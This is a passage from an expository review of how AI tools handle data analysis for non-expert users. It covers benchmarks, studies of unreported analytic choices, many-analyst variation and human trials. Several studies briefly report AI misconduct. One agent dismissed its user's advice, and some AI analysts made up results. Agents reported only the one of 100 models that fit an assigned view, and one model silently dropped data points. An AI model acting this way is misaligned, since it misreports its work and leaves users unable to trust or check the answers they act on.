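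*IDA-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares AI agents with human analysts, but on the accuracy of their predictions rather than the questions they raise. It uses 25 recent analyses published on Kaggle, a data science website. For each one, a language model played the original analyst and guided an agent through the task step by step. The agent succeeded if its predictions were at least as accurate as the human analyst's. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each succeeded on 40% of the tasks, DeepSeek-V3 on 24%, DeepSeek-R1 on 12% and o3 on 4%.

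The simulated user supplied the human's insights, about eight per task, and the researchers told the agents to follow its requests strictly. The benchmark therefore measures how well an agent uses an expert's guidance, which a non-expert user can't give. Counting an agent's questions can also mislead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to press ahead, and once dismissed the user's advice and submitted an earlier result. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept restating its plan and asking for approval, sometimes until it ran out of turns. Gemini would look like the more careful analyst by that count, even though a request for approval reveals nothing new about the data.

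### Requests that assume something false

If the shop manager asks how much the email raised purchases, she is assuming that it did, which an experienced analyst would check first. *AbstentionBench* (2025) applies a similar standard to general questions, such as whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds. A model passes if it declines to answer or points out that leopards don't have wings, and fails if it just compares the speeds. According to the paper's subtitle, models trained to reason "fail on unanswerable questions". *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) examines why models answer such questions, and one of its tests has 1,374 prompts, half with a false premise.

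Here too, AI tools can notice a problem without acting on it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites research in which models often flagged an ambiguity when asked about it but otherwise answered directly, and in which agents that named a risk often went ahead anyway.

A false premise about data is harder for a model to detect than one about leopards. A model can use its training to correct a claim that leopards have wings, but it has to examine the shop's file to check whether the email worked. If the file doesn't record customer type, the data will appear to confirm the premise.

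No published test seems to be devoted to false premises in data-analysis requests. Lee's business benchmark, where some tasks call for a refusal, probably comes closest. The models that Jia and colleagues tested were good at identifying faulty data, but the questions, unlike routine analysis requests, indicated that there was a fault to find.

*Intent Graph* (Yang, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that breaks a broad question into possible analyses, links the ideas in it to columns in the data, and lets the user challenge those links. This could reveal that a file has no suitable data for the question, but the researchers have not yet tested the system with users.

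### Choosing the question that matters most

A busy manager might answer two or three questions before she loses patience, so the order matters. Data Therapist ranks its questions with a simple formula:

score = originality + recency + importance

Each part ranges from 1 to 5. Originality measures how much a question differs from earlier ones, and importance is a language model's estimate of how much the answer would clarify the dataset or bring new insight. Recency starts at 5 and drops by one each time the user adds a note.

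Suppose the shop manager used this tool. A question about how the team chose the email's recipients might score 5 for importance and 3 for originality, but only 1 for recency if she had written several notes since it appeared, for a total of 9. A new question about who maintains the customer file might score 2 for importance, 4 for originality and 5 for recency, for a total of 11, so the tool would show it first. The formula suits a long interview meant to cover everything, but it does not include the decision that depends on the data. Shin and colleagues did not test whether the top-ranked questions were the most useful.

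No published study seems to have compared AI tools with professional statisticians in consultations. A direct test could withhold one decisive fact from both, such as how the team chose the recipients, and let each ask only one question.

The nearest comparisons between people and models cover other parts of an analyst's job. *Are Large Language Models Good Statisticians?* (2024) tested both on choosing statistical methods and relevant columns for questions that were already set. The models of the time had particular trouble judging whether a method applied. Data Therapist compared a model's questions with a person's, but that person was running a data visualisation study, not advising on an analysis.

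A proper comparison might find only a small gap between AI tools and experienced analysts. In Kimball's cases, a trained statistician failed to ask because he was busy, uninterested or didn't want a long phone call. Those reasons don't apply to an AI tool, which can ask questions at any hour at almost no cost.

### Asking the tool for the list

The optimistic view is that models can already produce the questions analysts ask, because textbooks and web pages like SC-CTSI's are full of them. A user could then tell the tool to first ask what an experienced statistician would want to know about where the data came from and what the answer is for. She could reuse the same instruction for every file without knowing what Simpson's paradox is.

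The target-choice study gives this view some support. Newer models produced the right program almost every time when given a hint in plain words, so they already contained the necessary knowledge. The improvement from older to newer models also suggests that users may need to give fewer hints in future.

But a person has to know to ask for the list, and the shop manager has no reason to ask because she thinks her question is already complete. The hint in the study was also quite specific. For child protection, it was that outcomes might differ between investigated and uninvestigated cases because investigating "may have protective effects". A hotline worker would know this from experience, but someone who knew to include it in the request would already have done the analyst's hardest thinking. None of the seven versions included a general instruction to ask what a statistician would ask,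 so the study can't show whether one would work as well.

Developers could answer the objection by building the instruction into their tools, as Enríquez and colleagues propose for checks on the data. But the standard list did worst in Data Therapist, where the experts often deleted its questions and most said the list was not particularly relevant. Someone who wanted a bar chart would soon stop using a tool that asked her all 30 of SC-CTSI's questions. She would be much more likely to accept two default questions, about how the data were collected and whether the groups were alike to begin with. Those two would have caught the problems with both the discount email and the clinic's reminders, though nobody has tested how many ordinary analyses they would improve.

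## Choices the tool makes without telling the user

A tool that asked those two questions would still have to make dozens of smaller choices on its own, such as how to handle blank cells and which rows to count. A silent assumption is one of these choices that affects the answer but that the tool doesn't report.

### Two correct averages

A retailer owns two shops. Last month one took 100 orders of £20 and the other took 10 orders of £80. When she asks an AI tool for the average order value, it can average across orders:

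(100 × £20 + 10 × £80) / 110 ≈ £25.45

It can also average across shops:

(£20 + £80) / 2 = £50

Both averages are defensible. The first is right for predicting takings, because multiplying it by the number of orders gives the total. The second counts each shop equally, and might suit her if she wants a rough guess at what customers would spend per order in a third shop. If the tool replies only that her average order value is £50, she can't tell which average she has. She might multiply £50 by 110 orders and budget for £5,500, when the same number of orders brought in £2,800.

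The same choice mattered in an influential study which reported that high public debt slows economic growth. The study averaged growth within each country first and then across countries, so a country with one year of high debt counted as much as a country with many. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) recount in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* that correcting the data and counting every year equally changed the growth figure for high-debt countries from −0.1% to 2.2% a year. Part of that change came from the corrections, but readers of the original figure had no easy way to see that the averaging mattered.

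### How often models leave a choice unreported

In November 2026, Xu and colleagues published a study of how language models handle such choices when they turn a plain request into a database query. The researchers wrote 204 sets of three requests about real databases on subjects such as film rental, baseball and banking. In each set, two requests each spelled out one reading, and the third left the choice open.

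In one set, the request was for the average rental price of films per day. A model can average the films' daily prices, or divide the average price by the average rental period. If two films both cost $6, one for two days and the other for six, the first method gives ($3 + $1) / 2 = $2 and the second gives $6 / 4 = $1.50. When the request didn't specify a method, all four models tested used the first. Two of them mentioned the choice, and only one of those also gave the other figure.

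The instructions told the models to state any important assumption and to add queries for other readings, which ordinary users rarely ask for. Even so, Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned both readings in only 58% of the sets where it could compute each one separately. The figure was 48% for GPT-6 Sol, 31% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 15% for GPT-6 Luna. Across all the sets, the models mentioned the choice between 38% and 70% of the time. They could usually compute the readings they left out. When asked for the missing reading alone, they computed it correctly in 72% to 94% of those sets.

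The two readings gave different answers in all 204 sets, but only because Xu and colleagues kept no choice that left the answer unchanged. Their figures for BIRD, a standard benchmark of database questions, are a better guide to how often these choices matter. They found 664 BIRD questions that left such a choice open, and switching to the other reading changed the answer to 156 of them, or 23%. Some of the changes were large:

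| Question | Benchmark's answer | Other reading |
|---|---|---|
| How many accounts in North Bohemia made a transaction with a certain bank? | 2,260 (matching records) | 55 (accounts) |
| How many patients with a certain diagnosis have a normal protein level? | 780 (lab records) | 37 (patients) |
| How many banned cards have a white border? | 258 (rows) | 89 (cards) |
| Who is the tallest superhero? | One hero | Two heroes, who tie |

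*Questions paraphrased from Xu and colleagues.*

In the first three rows, most people would call the benchmark's own answer wrong, because someone who asks how many accounts did something probably wants each account counted once.

The models reported some kinds of choice more often than others. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave both readings in 68% of the sets about what to average over (the retailer's problem), but in only one of the 22 sets about ties. Users also can't rely on the models to choose consistently. On the researchers' own sets about ties and counting, the models mostly took the simpler reading, while on similar BIRD questions they more often took the other reading.

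When a model's answer included the interpretation it had used, that interpretation matched its query at least 99% of the time. The models also almost never flagged a choice that the request had already settled. Stated assumptions are therefore worth reading, and the main problem is that so many are left out.

Software could look for choices that the tool doesn't tell the user about. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) defines a silent decision as one that is present in an analysis's code but missing from its written report. The system links each decision in the code to the sentence that describes it, so it can identify decisions with no matching sentence. It was built for researchers who study large collections of analyses, but the same comparison could run on a single reply before a user reads it.

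### How choices multiply

A specification is the full set of choices that defines one analysis. The clinic manager's question about reminders could easily involve five of them:

- whether to drop appointments with no attendance recorded, count them as missed or count them as kept (3 options)
- whether a late cancellation counts as missed (2)
- whether to compare appointments or patients (2)
- whether to adjust for age (2)
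- whether to include March, when one therapist was on leave (2)

That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 specifications. Some are better than others, but a competent analyst could defend many of them. The manager sees the result of only one. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this branching set of possible analyses the garden of forking paths.

The many-analysts method measures how much the choices matter by giving the same data and question to many analysts who work separately. In the best-known study with human analysts, 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Significant evidence that they do was found by 20 teams, but not by the other 9. Such studies take months to organise with people, but AI analysts can repeat them in hours.

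### Many AI analysts, one dataset

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) is the largest of the AI studies. It covers 4,946 runs of AI analysts, using four models and three datasets: the football data, an experiment on AI help for programmers, and American election surveys. Each analyst received a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, then decided how to clean the data, which variables to include and what model to fit. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and passed 3,303, or 67%.

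The runs that passed still disagreed widely. The hypothesis for the election surveys was that people who watch more TV news hold policy views that fit their ideology more closely. Estimates of the effect ranged from negative to positive, and runs often reached opposite conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis. The other two datasets showed similar disagreement. The researchers had fixed the quantity to be estimated in advance, so different ideas of what to measure can't explain the disagreement.

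The choice of model also mattered. With the same neutral instructions, the auditor rejected 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs and 29% of Claude Haiku 4.5's, some because the analyst had made up results. On the football and programming data, models with identical instructions could differ considerably in how often they found support for the hypothesis. Switching to a cheaper model may therefore change the answer as well as make it less reliable.

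Sometimes one choice produces nearly all of the disagreement. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI agents ten years of trading records for a large American investment fund. One task was to estimate how fast trading volume had changed. The middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Some agents had measured volume in dollars and others in number of shares, and this choice explained 95% of the variation. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned at most 0.25 points. The two measures grow at different rates when the share price changes, so a reader can't interpret "volume grew by 6% a year" without knowing which one the analyst used.

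Gao and Xiao then had AI reviewers comment on each report, which barely reduced the disagreement. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports greatly reduced it, but mostly because the agents copied them.

Other evidence suggests that newer agents disagree less. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) used data from a project in which 73 human teams had tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They ran two agents 20 times each, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Claude Code found no support for the hypothesis in 18 runs, and Codex found none in 17. The agents' estimates were mostly close to those of the human teams.

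Any two of Codex's models typically shared about 70% of their methodological choices, compared with about 45% for the human teams and for Claude Code. Using similar methods makes the answers more consistent but not necessarily better. Both agents, for example, were more likely than the human teams to restrict the analysis to the 13 countries that an earlier paper had used. Gao and Xiao's agents also tried a narrower range of methods than human researchers had. The spread among AI analysts may therefore understate how much defensible analyses can differ.

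### The same request, repeated

Bertran and colleagues varied the models and instructions, but answers can differ even when both stay the same. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked six models to analyse 12 years of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The researchers wrote the instructions much as a manager would for a junior analyst and ran each set-up ten times, for 480 attempts in all. One step was to fit a line relating each department's reappointment rate to its number of appointments.

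The slope of that line varied between runs, and sometimes even changed direction. Most of the differences began with how the data was prepared. For instance, sorting the records differently changed which appointment counted as a person's first and which counted as a reappointment. Some runs differed even at a temperature of zero, the setting at which a model should nearly always pick the most likely next word.

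Most of the slopes were too close to zero to be statistically significant, so readers who checked for significance would usually have reached the same conclusion from any run, unlike readers who looked only at whether the line went up or down. The models also had to write code without seeing its output. Current tools can inspect their output and fix mistakes, which may reduce the variation between runs.

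In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) repeated 41 questions from university courses 100 times each, mostly with GPT-4o. They scored each reply from 0 to 3 for finishing the task, getting the right answer and supplying code that ran. They then measured instability on a scale from 0, when every run gets the same score, to 1, when half the runs get full marks and half get nothing. For data preparation, instability was 0 on easy tasks, 0.66 on medium ones and 0.81 on hard ones. It reached 0.99 on medium-difficulty charts and 1.00 on hard tasks in fitting predictive models.

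GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones would probably do much better on coursework. The score also combines failures that users would notice, such as a task that never finishes, with wrong answers they might miss.

Repeated runs agreed more closely in *Benchmarking LLM-based agents for single-cell omics analysis* (2025), which tested agents on data about the molecules in individual cells. Over three runs, the consistency of the results didn't change on most tasks, and any variation stayed within 10%. The wording of the instructions affected performance more than repetition did. Three runs are too few to reveal a rare disagreement, but the tests together suggest that results vary little on routine tasks with precise instructions. Results are more likely to vary when the request leaves data preparation to the tool, as most requests from non-experts do.

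### How the user's wording changes the result

People often reveal what they hope to find. The shop manager might ask the tool to show that the discount email raised purchases, instead of asking whether it did.

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested this kind of difference with invented data on 50 hospitals, some of which had merged. The researchers built price rises into three of six departments, so they knew the true effect was an average rise of about 4% by the end of the period, or about 2% in a simpler analysis of the whole period. Fourteen models received one of three requests. The neutral one asked whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. The second said the user wanted to show that they do, the third that they don't, and both told the model to use the data to show it. Half of the 2,160 responses were about the same data with the hospitals relabelled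 as shops.

They measured how far the last of these requests moved a model's estimate:

shift = (neutral estimate − estimate when asked to show no rise) / neutral estimate

A model that found a rise of 2% with neutral wording and 0.5% with the other wording would have a shift of 0.75. The models that were most accurate with neutral wording, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, often had some of the largest shifts. Allen and Peterson suggest that a capable model can analyse the data in more ways and is better at inferring what the user wants.

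This could be seen as following instructions rather than as bad judgement, because a user who says "show this effect" has asked for the best case for it. But a non-expert may use those words without wanting a one-sided analysis, and would then read the result as a finding. Asking the tool to determine whether the effect is real avoids the ambiguity and takes no extra effort.

Studies disagree on whether merely stating a belief has the same effect. The agents in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* were given a short paragraph describing a view, such as that immigration weakens support for welfare, and told to analyse the data rigorously. On the immigration question, the gap between agents with opposing views was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained even when the data were shuffled to remove any connection between immigration and attitudes.

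The records of those runs show how the gap arose. Each agent tried ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. A reader of the final report would not know about the other 99. In the first round, agents with opposing views got nearly the same results. They then tried increasingly different models, and most chose a final result that fitted their assigned view better than their average result did. In 78% of the reports that human experts checked, most of the experts found no serious fault.

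Alizadeh and colleagues also gave their agents an anti-immigration view, but the agents' average estimates barely changed. The number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 out of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which could easily be chance. This may be compatible with the other study's result, because Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run, whereas the other study used the single result each agent chose to report and so included any bias in that choice. The other study also compared two opposing views with each other, rather than one view with no view. Bertran and colleagues found an effect between these two, with only modest differences between hopeful and sceptical analysts. In some of these studies, agents were also told outright to hunt for a particular result, which could shift conclusions much further.

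The wording of a request can also change how a model describes fixed results. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, had a model write 480 reports from summaries of finished studies. Another model judged whether each report had the facts right. With a neutral request, the model described a real effect correctly in all 30 reports. When asked for brutal criticism with no benefit of the doubt, it cast unjustified doubt on the same effect in 29 of 30 reports. For every type of result, the harsh request also made the tone more negative in at least 83% of reports.

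People sometimes check an analysis by asking a chatbot to criticize it harshly, but these figures suggest that the reply is a poor guide to whether the analysis is sound. Asking for complete honesty worked much better. It caused factual errors only for a small, inconclusive study, in 4 of 30 reports.

### What one run hides

A researcher who runs an analysis 20 times can see that 17 runs reached one conclusion and 3 reached the other. The clinic manager runs it once, so she can't tell whether her result is one of the 3. The margin of error in the report, if it has one, doesn't help her because it normally covers only chance variation in the data under one set of analysis choices, not how much the answer would change under another.

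She could run the analysis again, but a few repeats often miss the disagreement. If a share p of runs reaches the minority conclusion, the chance that n separate runs include both conclusions is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − pⁿ

With p = 0.15, as for Codex on the immigration data, three runs would reveal the disagreement only 38% of the time. Ten runs would reveal it 80% of the time, but few people would run a spreadsheet question ten times. Repetition also can't reveal a choice that every run makes the same way, such as the method for computing the daily film price, which was the same for all four models.

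A user's expectations also affect what she sees. A manager who paid for a reminder system is more likely to ask how much it helped than whether it helped. She may also be more likely to rerun the analysis when the answer disappoints her, which would bias the answer she keeps towards what she already believed. This can happen even if she is honest and neither she nor the tool makes a mistake that a reviewer could point to.

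### Reporting more than one answer

One remedy is for the tool to run many specifications and report them all, which researchers call a multiverse analysis. They often plot the results as a specification curve, which sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and shows the choices behind each one below it. Bertran and colleagues want a similar report to accompany every AI-generated analysis.

Testing how a result changes under different analysis choices is no longer expensive. Gao and Xiao built a system in which one AI agent lists the choices behind a published paper, a second rejects options that are not statistically valid, a third runs the remaining analyses and a fourth checks the work. They applied it to ten papers and produced 1,755 estimates, at tens of dollars per paper. In eight of the ten papers, fewer than half of the valid analyses gave a statistically significant effect in the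 published direction. The papers generally did not mention the choices most able to overturn their conclusions.

It is less clear whether a lay reader could use such a report. The closest test is in *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026). Its 48 participants knew some statistics, but not enough to build a multiverse analysis themselves. They stated a belief about a question, such as whether having children affects how often people have affairs, and stated it again after seeing AI-generated results. Each person saw one result for one question and either three or nine results for another.

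The researchers measured how much weight people gave to the result:

weight = (final belief − first belief) / (result shown − first belief)

People gave an extreme result about 0.28 less weight when they saw it alongside other results. A weight of 0.6 means that someone who started at 0 and saw a result of 10 ended at 6. Their final beliefs were also closer to the middle of the nine results, but they spent over two minutes longer and found the task harder. Seeing three results worked nearly as well as seeing nine.

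This is encouraging, but the single result was always the lowest or highest of the nine, so the test shows how much seeing several results helps people who would otherwise have seen an extreme one. People's stated uncertainty also hardly grew. Many seem to have moved towards the middle of the results without becoming less sure, although there is no particular reason for the middle to be right. Some looked for the one correct analysis, and one person chose the result that best matched their own beliefs. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked what people would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific alternative variable or model, which means that few would have thought of the other analyses without seeing them.

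A single number might be easier to read than a chart. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* proposes the m-value, the probability that a plausible analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. If 4 of 100 plausible analyses do so, the m-value is 0.04, and the reported result is unusual. By this measure, 13.5% of the reported analyses in the human immigration study fell in the most extreme 5%. But the m-value depends on which analyses count as plausible, and a non-expert can't judge that.

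For everyday questions, a short reply with two answers may be enough. Xu and colleagues built a system that checks whether a request can be read in more than one way and, if so, computes an answer for each reading. Compared with giving a single answer, it raised the share of such requests for which every reading was answered by 29 to 63 percentage points. In simulated conversations, it also needed 35 to 41 fewer user replies per 100 requests than asking a clarifying question. The retailer would see that her average order value is £25.45, or £50 if each shop counts equally, and could pick the one she needs.

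She can make that choice because it depends on her purpose, but she could not choose between two ways of calculating a standard error, and listing both in a report would not help her. A tool could present the choices that depend on the user's purpose and settle the technical ones itself, mentioning them only if they change the conclusion. Nobody seems to have tested such a report on people with no statistical training.

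Balaji and colleagues note that about a third of the 1,120 choices recovered from Bertran and colleagues' runs did not fit the fixed list used to classify them, so a standard checklist would have missed many. Even a complete report covers only the choices that the data allow, and no analysis of the file can adjust for a fact missing from it, such as which of the online shop's customers are regulars.

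## How well non-experts do data tasks with AI help

Most of the tests described so far ran AI tools on their own or with simulated users. To learn how well someone like the clinic manager would do, researchers have to give real people a tool and some data, then grade their work. The strongest evidence that non-experts can do data tasks with AI help comes from a trial of this kind in spring 2024 at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a large management consultancy.

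### The Boston Consulting Group trial

In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues randomly split 986 consultants into two groups. One group could use ChatGPT with GPT-4, then its latest model, and the other could use Google and websites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Both groups got 15 to 20 minutes of training in their own tools. Many volunteers never started, and the main analysis covers the 487 who finished. More than 60% of the consultants had never written code or knew only the basics.

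Each person had 90 minutes for each of two tasks, drawn at random from three:

- **Coding:** write a program to clean and join two sales files, then find the five customers with the highest average in a given period.
- **Statistics:** correct a faulty AI-written plan for predicting which couples will take out a mortgage, interpret some plots and work out probabilities.
- **Prediction:** use past international football results to judge how predictable each match was, as the basis for an investment strategy.

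The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would get them wrong on its own. This made the trial a hard test, because AI doesn't always help people with work it can't do alone. In an earlier trial with 758 people, also at BCG, AI improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*).

For a benchmark, 44 of BCG's data scientists did the same tasks without AI.

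| Task | Gap without ChatGPT | Gap with ChatGPT | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 points | 14 points | 78% |
| Statistics | 32 points | 12 points | 63% |
| Prediction | 0.43 | 0.26 | 40% |

*Average distance from the data scientists' benchmark, from Wiles and colleagues. The prediction score measures how far a person's answers were from the nearest data scientist's, on a scale from 0 to 1.*

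On the coding task, the remaining gap between consultants using ChatGPT and data scientists was small enough to be due to chance. On the other two tasks, the data scientists were still clearly ahead. People with the least coding experience gained the most in coding and statistics. Consultants who had never written code reached 84% of the benchmark on the coding task with ChatGPT and 29% without it, according to *GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities* (Sack, Krayer and colleagues, 2024), BCG's own account of the trial.

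ChatGPT users also did well at correcting the faulty plan, scoring about 3 points below the data scientists, while the other group scored 42 points below them. However, the ChatGPT users had been told that the plan contained errors, and a person reading an ordinary AI reply does not know whether it has any.

The coding score needs some care, because it counts correct steps rather than correct answers. Only five of the 167 ChatGPT users who submitted the task named the right five customers, and nobody in the other group did. The researchers had planned to mark the answer simply as right or wrong, but switched to counting steps because so few people finished correctly in the time. A long chain of steps is unforgiving. Someone with a 90% chance of getting each of ten steps right, independently, gets all ten right only about a third of the time:

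0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If a manager wants to send gifts to her five best customers, one wrong name makes the list wrong, even if most of the program was sound. The ChatGPT users' weakest stage was handling missing, junk and duplicate values, where they were about 20 points behind the data scientists. They were less than 10 points behind on the stages before and after.

### What the consultants did not learn

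After the tasks, everyone answered five questions on coding, probability and machine learning without ChatGPT. The two groups did about equally well, and consultants who had just used ChatGPT to write a working program knew no more about programming than those who had struggled without it. The paper's title uses the word "exoskeleton" because the ability lasted only as long as people had the tool. The quiz was a harsh test of learning, since nobody had been told to expect it and each task took at most an hour and a half.

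Using ChatGPT also made people worse at judging what it could do. The researchers asked participants how likely GPT-4 was to solve each of seven problems. On the four it could almost never solve, people who had used ChatGPT were 5 to 10 percentage points more confident in it than people who had not. One of these problems was to pick out the cities with even-numbered populations from a list, where ChatGPT users put the chance of success at 80% and the other group put it at 74%.

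Workers who had overrated GPT-4 before the trial still gained 16 points on the statistics task. Everyone else gained 25 points, but the difference could be due to chance. People can apparently benefit from a tool without knowing its limits, at least on average and on tasks like these.

### What the trial supplied

The consultants had several advantages over the clinic manager. Someone else had written the questions and made sure that the files contained the data needed to answer them. The instructions for the coding task explained how to treat missing, junk and duplicate values, choices that a tool would otherwise have made without telling the user. Participants had been trained to prompt ChatGPT on technical problems. Most had a master's degree, and many had cleaned data before in no-code software. Sack and colleagues call this critical, because it meant participants knew what a correct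 output should look like.

The researchers also had data scientists' work to mark the results against, which the clinic manager does not.

The tasks left little room for formulation errors like the one in the discount email analysis. Only the prediction task left much of the framing to the participants, who had to decide what "predictable" meant and how to measure it, and ChatGPT closed the smallest share of the gap there. Sack and colleagues explain that ChatGPT was likely to misunderstand the goal when people pasted in the whole task without breaking it up. They also report that ChatGPT users were more likely to be led astray than people working without it, although ChatGPT users scored better on average. Some people probably gained a lot from ChatGPT on this task while others were misled by it.

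All eight authors had ties to companies with an interest in the result. Six worked or had worked for BCG, one worked for OpenAI, and Wiles was a paid consultant to BCG during the experiment. But they registered their plans in advance, assigned people at random and published the unflattering findings about learning and overconfidence. The main result is probably sound for the tasks they set.

The 2024 result is also out of date, since current tools can probably do the coding task with little help. Non-experts should therefore come closer to the benchmark today on well-specified work like this. But a new result would mostly measure the tool, and would show even less about how people cope with a task nobody has specified for them.

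### Analysing school data

In a laboratory study from the same months, *Exploring the Potential of Generative AI to Support Non-experts in Learning Analytics*, Ochoa, Huang and Shao (2025) examined whether administrators, teachers and students could use ChatGPT with GPT-4 to analyse educational data and answer the kind of question that comes up in a school. The 39 participants were all graduate students in educational technology, and three of them also taught in schools. A screening test classed 11 as novices, 15 as intermediates and 13 as experts in data analysis.

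The easy task was to find struggling students and difficult subjects in a table of marks. The medium task was to clean up quiz scores, some typed as words such as "eighty", and compare two ways of learning. The hard task was to turn a log of online reading into a network diagram and join it to other files.

Novices averaged 21.4 out of 30 points, intermediates 23.2 and experts 24.2. Novices who had failed the simplest questions in the screening test got most of the way through tasks that normally require a course in data science. The study had no group without ChatGPT, because the researchers thought novices could not have done any of the tasks without it.

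The paper reports that novices averaged 5.4 out of 10 on the hard task and both other groups averaged 9.0, a difference that doesn't show up in the totals. Those figures don't fit its overall average of about 7, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but other results suggest that some novices did badly. When the researchers grouped participants by their pattern of scores, four of the 11 novices fell into a group that averaged 9 on the easy task and 2 on the hard one. Four others were in the group that averaged 9 on everything, so being a novice was a poor guide to how any one person would do.

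Participants' scores were more closely related to what they did after ChatGPT replied. Those who more often checked a result, for example by looking at the spreadsheet or using a calculator, scored higher, as did those who more often considered what a result meant for a school. One participant asked ChatGPT what percentage of students had struggled in maths, opened the file in Excel to compare, and then decided that 10% wasn't many. Checking may have raised the scores, or more able people may check more often.

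Technical vocabulary made no clear difference to the scores, unlike in Jia and colleagues' tests. The school tasks specified most of what to calculate, so participants could be precise in plain words.

Ochoa and colleagues are enthusiastic about these results but don't think untrained teachers can rely on ChatGPT alone yet, since a real analysis has to be right every time. The scoring was also generous, because participants could earn up to 4 of the 5 points for a nearly correct request even if their result was wrong. The novices had been the most confident group before they started.

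### A task that the data could not answer

Few later experiments test people outside their own field. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) compared 13 models, but gave consultants, managers and data analysts tasks from their own professions. In *From Clicks to Conversations*, Wen, Kochhar and colleagues (2025) had 51 people of mixed backgrounds do statistical tasks with menu-based software and with a conversational agent. They concluded that such agents reduce mental effort and are easier to learn, but this doesn't mean that people get more answers right with them.

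*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative recent study, though it is small. It observed 20 professionals at a technology company as they worked with an agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It classed 8 as experts in data science and 12 as novices, based on how they rated their own experience. The novices were designers, product managers and software engineers.

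The task came from the company's hiring process for data scientists. Participants had to build a model to predict which employees would leave, using data that, as noted in the instructions, did not record who had left. To do well, they had to find a reasonable substitute for the missing information and acknowledge how little the result could prove.

Without guidance, the agent invented the missing column from the same data it then used to make predictions. Suppose it labels everyone who works short hours and sends few emails as a leaver, then trains a model to predict leavers from hours and emails. The model will be right more than 90% of the time because it has learned the agent's labeling rule, not who actually leaves. The high accuracy makes this method error look like a success.

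| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Produced a complete program with example results | 6 of 12 | 2 of 8 |
| Average score for validity | 50% | 59% |
| Average score for understanding their own analysis | 22% | 51% |
| Models with the circular error | 7 of 9 | 4 of 6 |

*From Ma and colleagues.*

The novices finished more of the task than the experts, and their work was only slightly less valid, but they understood much less of it. Of the ten novices the researchers could assess on this point, only one could say what information their model used. None of the people who handed in a circular model, including the four experts, had noticed the problem.

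These numbers are too small to establish a difference in validity, and Ma and colleagues present their findings as ideas for larger studies. Participants also had only 30 minutes for an assignment that job applicants could spend days on, and experts who stopped to explore the data often ran out of time. With more time, they might have finished and caught the error.

The more people delegated to the agent, the more complete their work was (a correlation of 0.59) and the less they understood it (0.73). One novice, a designer, sent only two messages, one with the instructions pasted in and one asking whether the result met the requirements. He got a complete notebook that he could not explain. Another novice designer spent the session asking the agent about concepts and built nothing.

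The Wiles trial and this study are compatible, though their results seem to conflict. In both, AI let people without the skills produce work close to that of specialists. The BCG tasks had a sound way to reach an answer, so people who produced more of the work mostly got more of it right. In this study, the data could not directly answer the question, and people produced just as much work but got most of it wrong.

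### Beginners making charts

Even Ma's novices worked in technology, and some could program. The 20 participants in *Vibe Visualizing* (Lee, Ward and colleagues, 2026) were closer to the clinic manager. They were students and working people with no training in data science or design and no experience of making charts, even in Excel. Each used ChatGPT for three tasks about films or cars, such as showing a film investor which genres perform better, and wrote down three to five findings per task.

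In 26 of the 60 sessions, participants got at least one chart that was hard or impossible to read, recorded a false finding, or both. Of the 178 charts, 42 had serious problems of this kind. Problems were less common among the findings, of which 11 were factually wrong, or roughly 4% to 6% of those recorded. Ten of the 11 came from charts with design problems, and in every case the participant had misread the chart rather than copied a false claim from ChatGPT.

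Some correct findings, like the retailer's average order value, depended on a choice the user never saw. Two participants asked about film budgets and earnings over time and got line charts that looked nearly identical but showed opposite trends. ChatGPT had averaged each year's figures for one participant and added them up for the other.

Charts had a similar number of design flaws whether participants left the design decisions to ChatGPT or took more control, by specifying how a chart should look or questioning what they got. All the unusable charts came from sessions where participants had taken more control. Detailed instructions help only if they are good, and beginners often can't tell whether theirs are. Some participants asked for things that were impossible to do well, such as giving each of 700 items its own colour, and ChatGPT usually tried anyway.

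Lee and colleagues also sent each session's opening message to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Neither produced an unusable chart. Gemini averaged about 0.7 design flaws per chart and Claude about 1.1, compared with 2.5 for ChatGPT's first replies. But Claude frequently left out data points without mentioning it. A beginner would see a cleaner chart and have less reason to suspect anything was missing.

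### How far AI carries people outside their field

An experiment at the British company IG tested whether the benefit of AI depends on how far a task is from a person's usual work. The task was writing an article, and this time data scientists were among the non-experts. The researchers explain in Fortune (2026) that they compared web analysts, who regularly write articles for the company's site, with marketing specialists and with data scientists and software developers. Everyone planned and then wrote an article, some with AI and some without.

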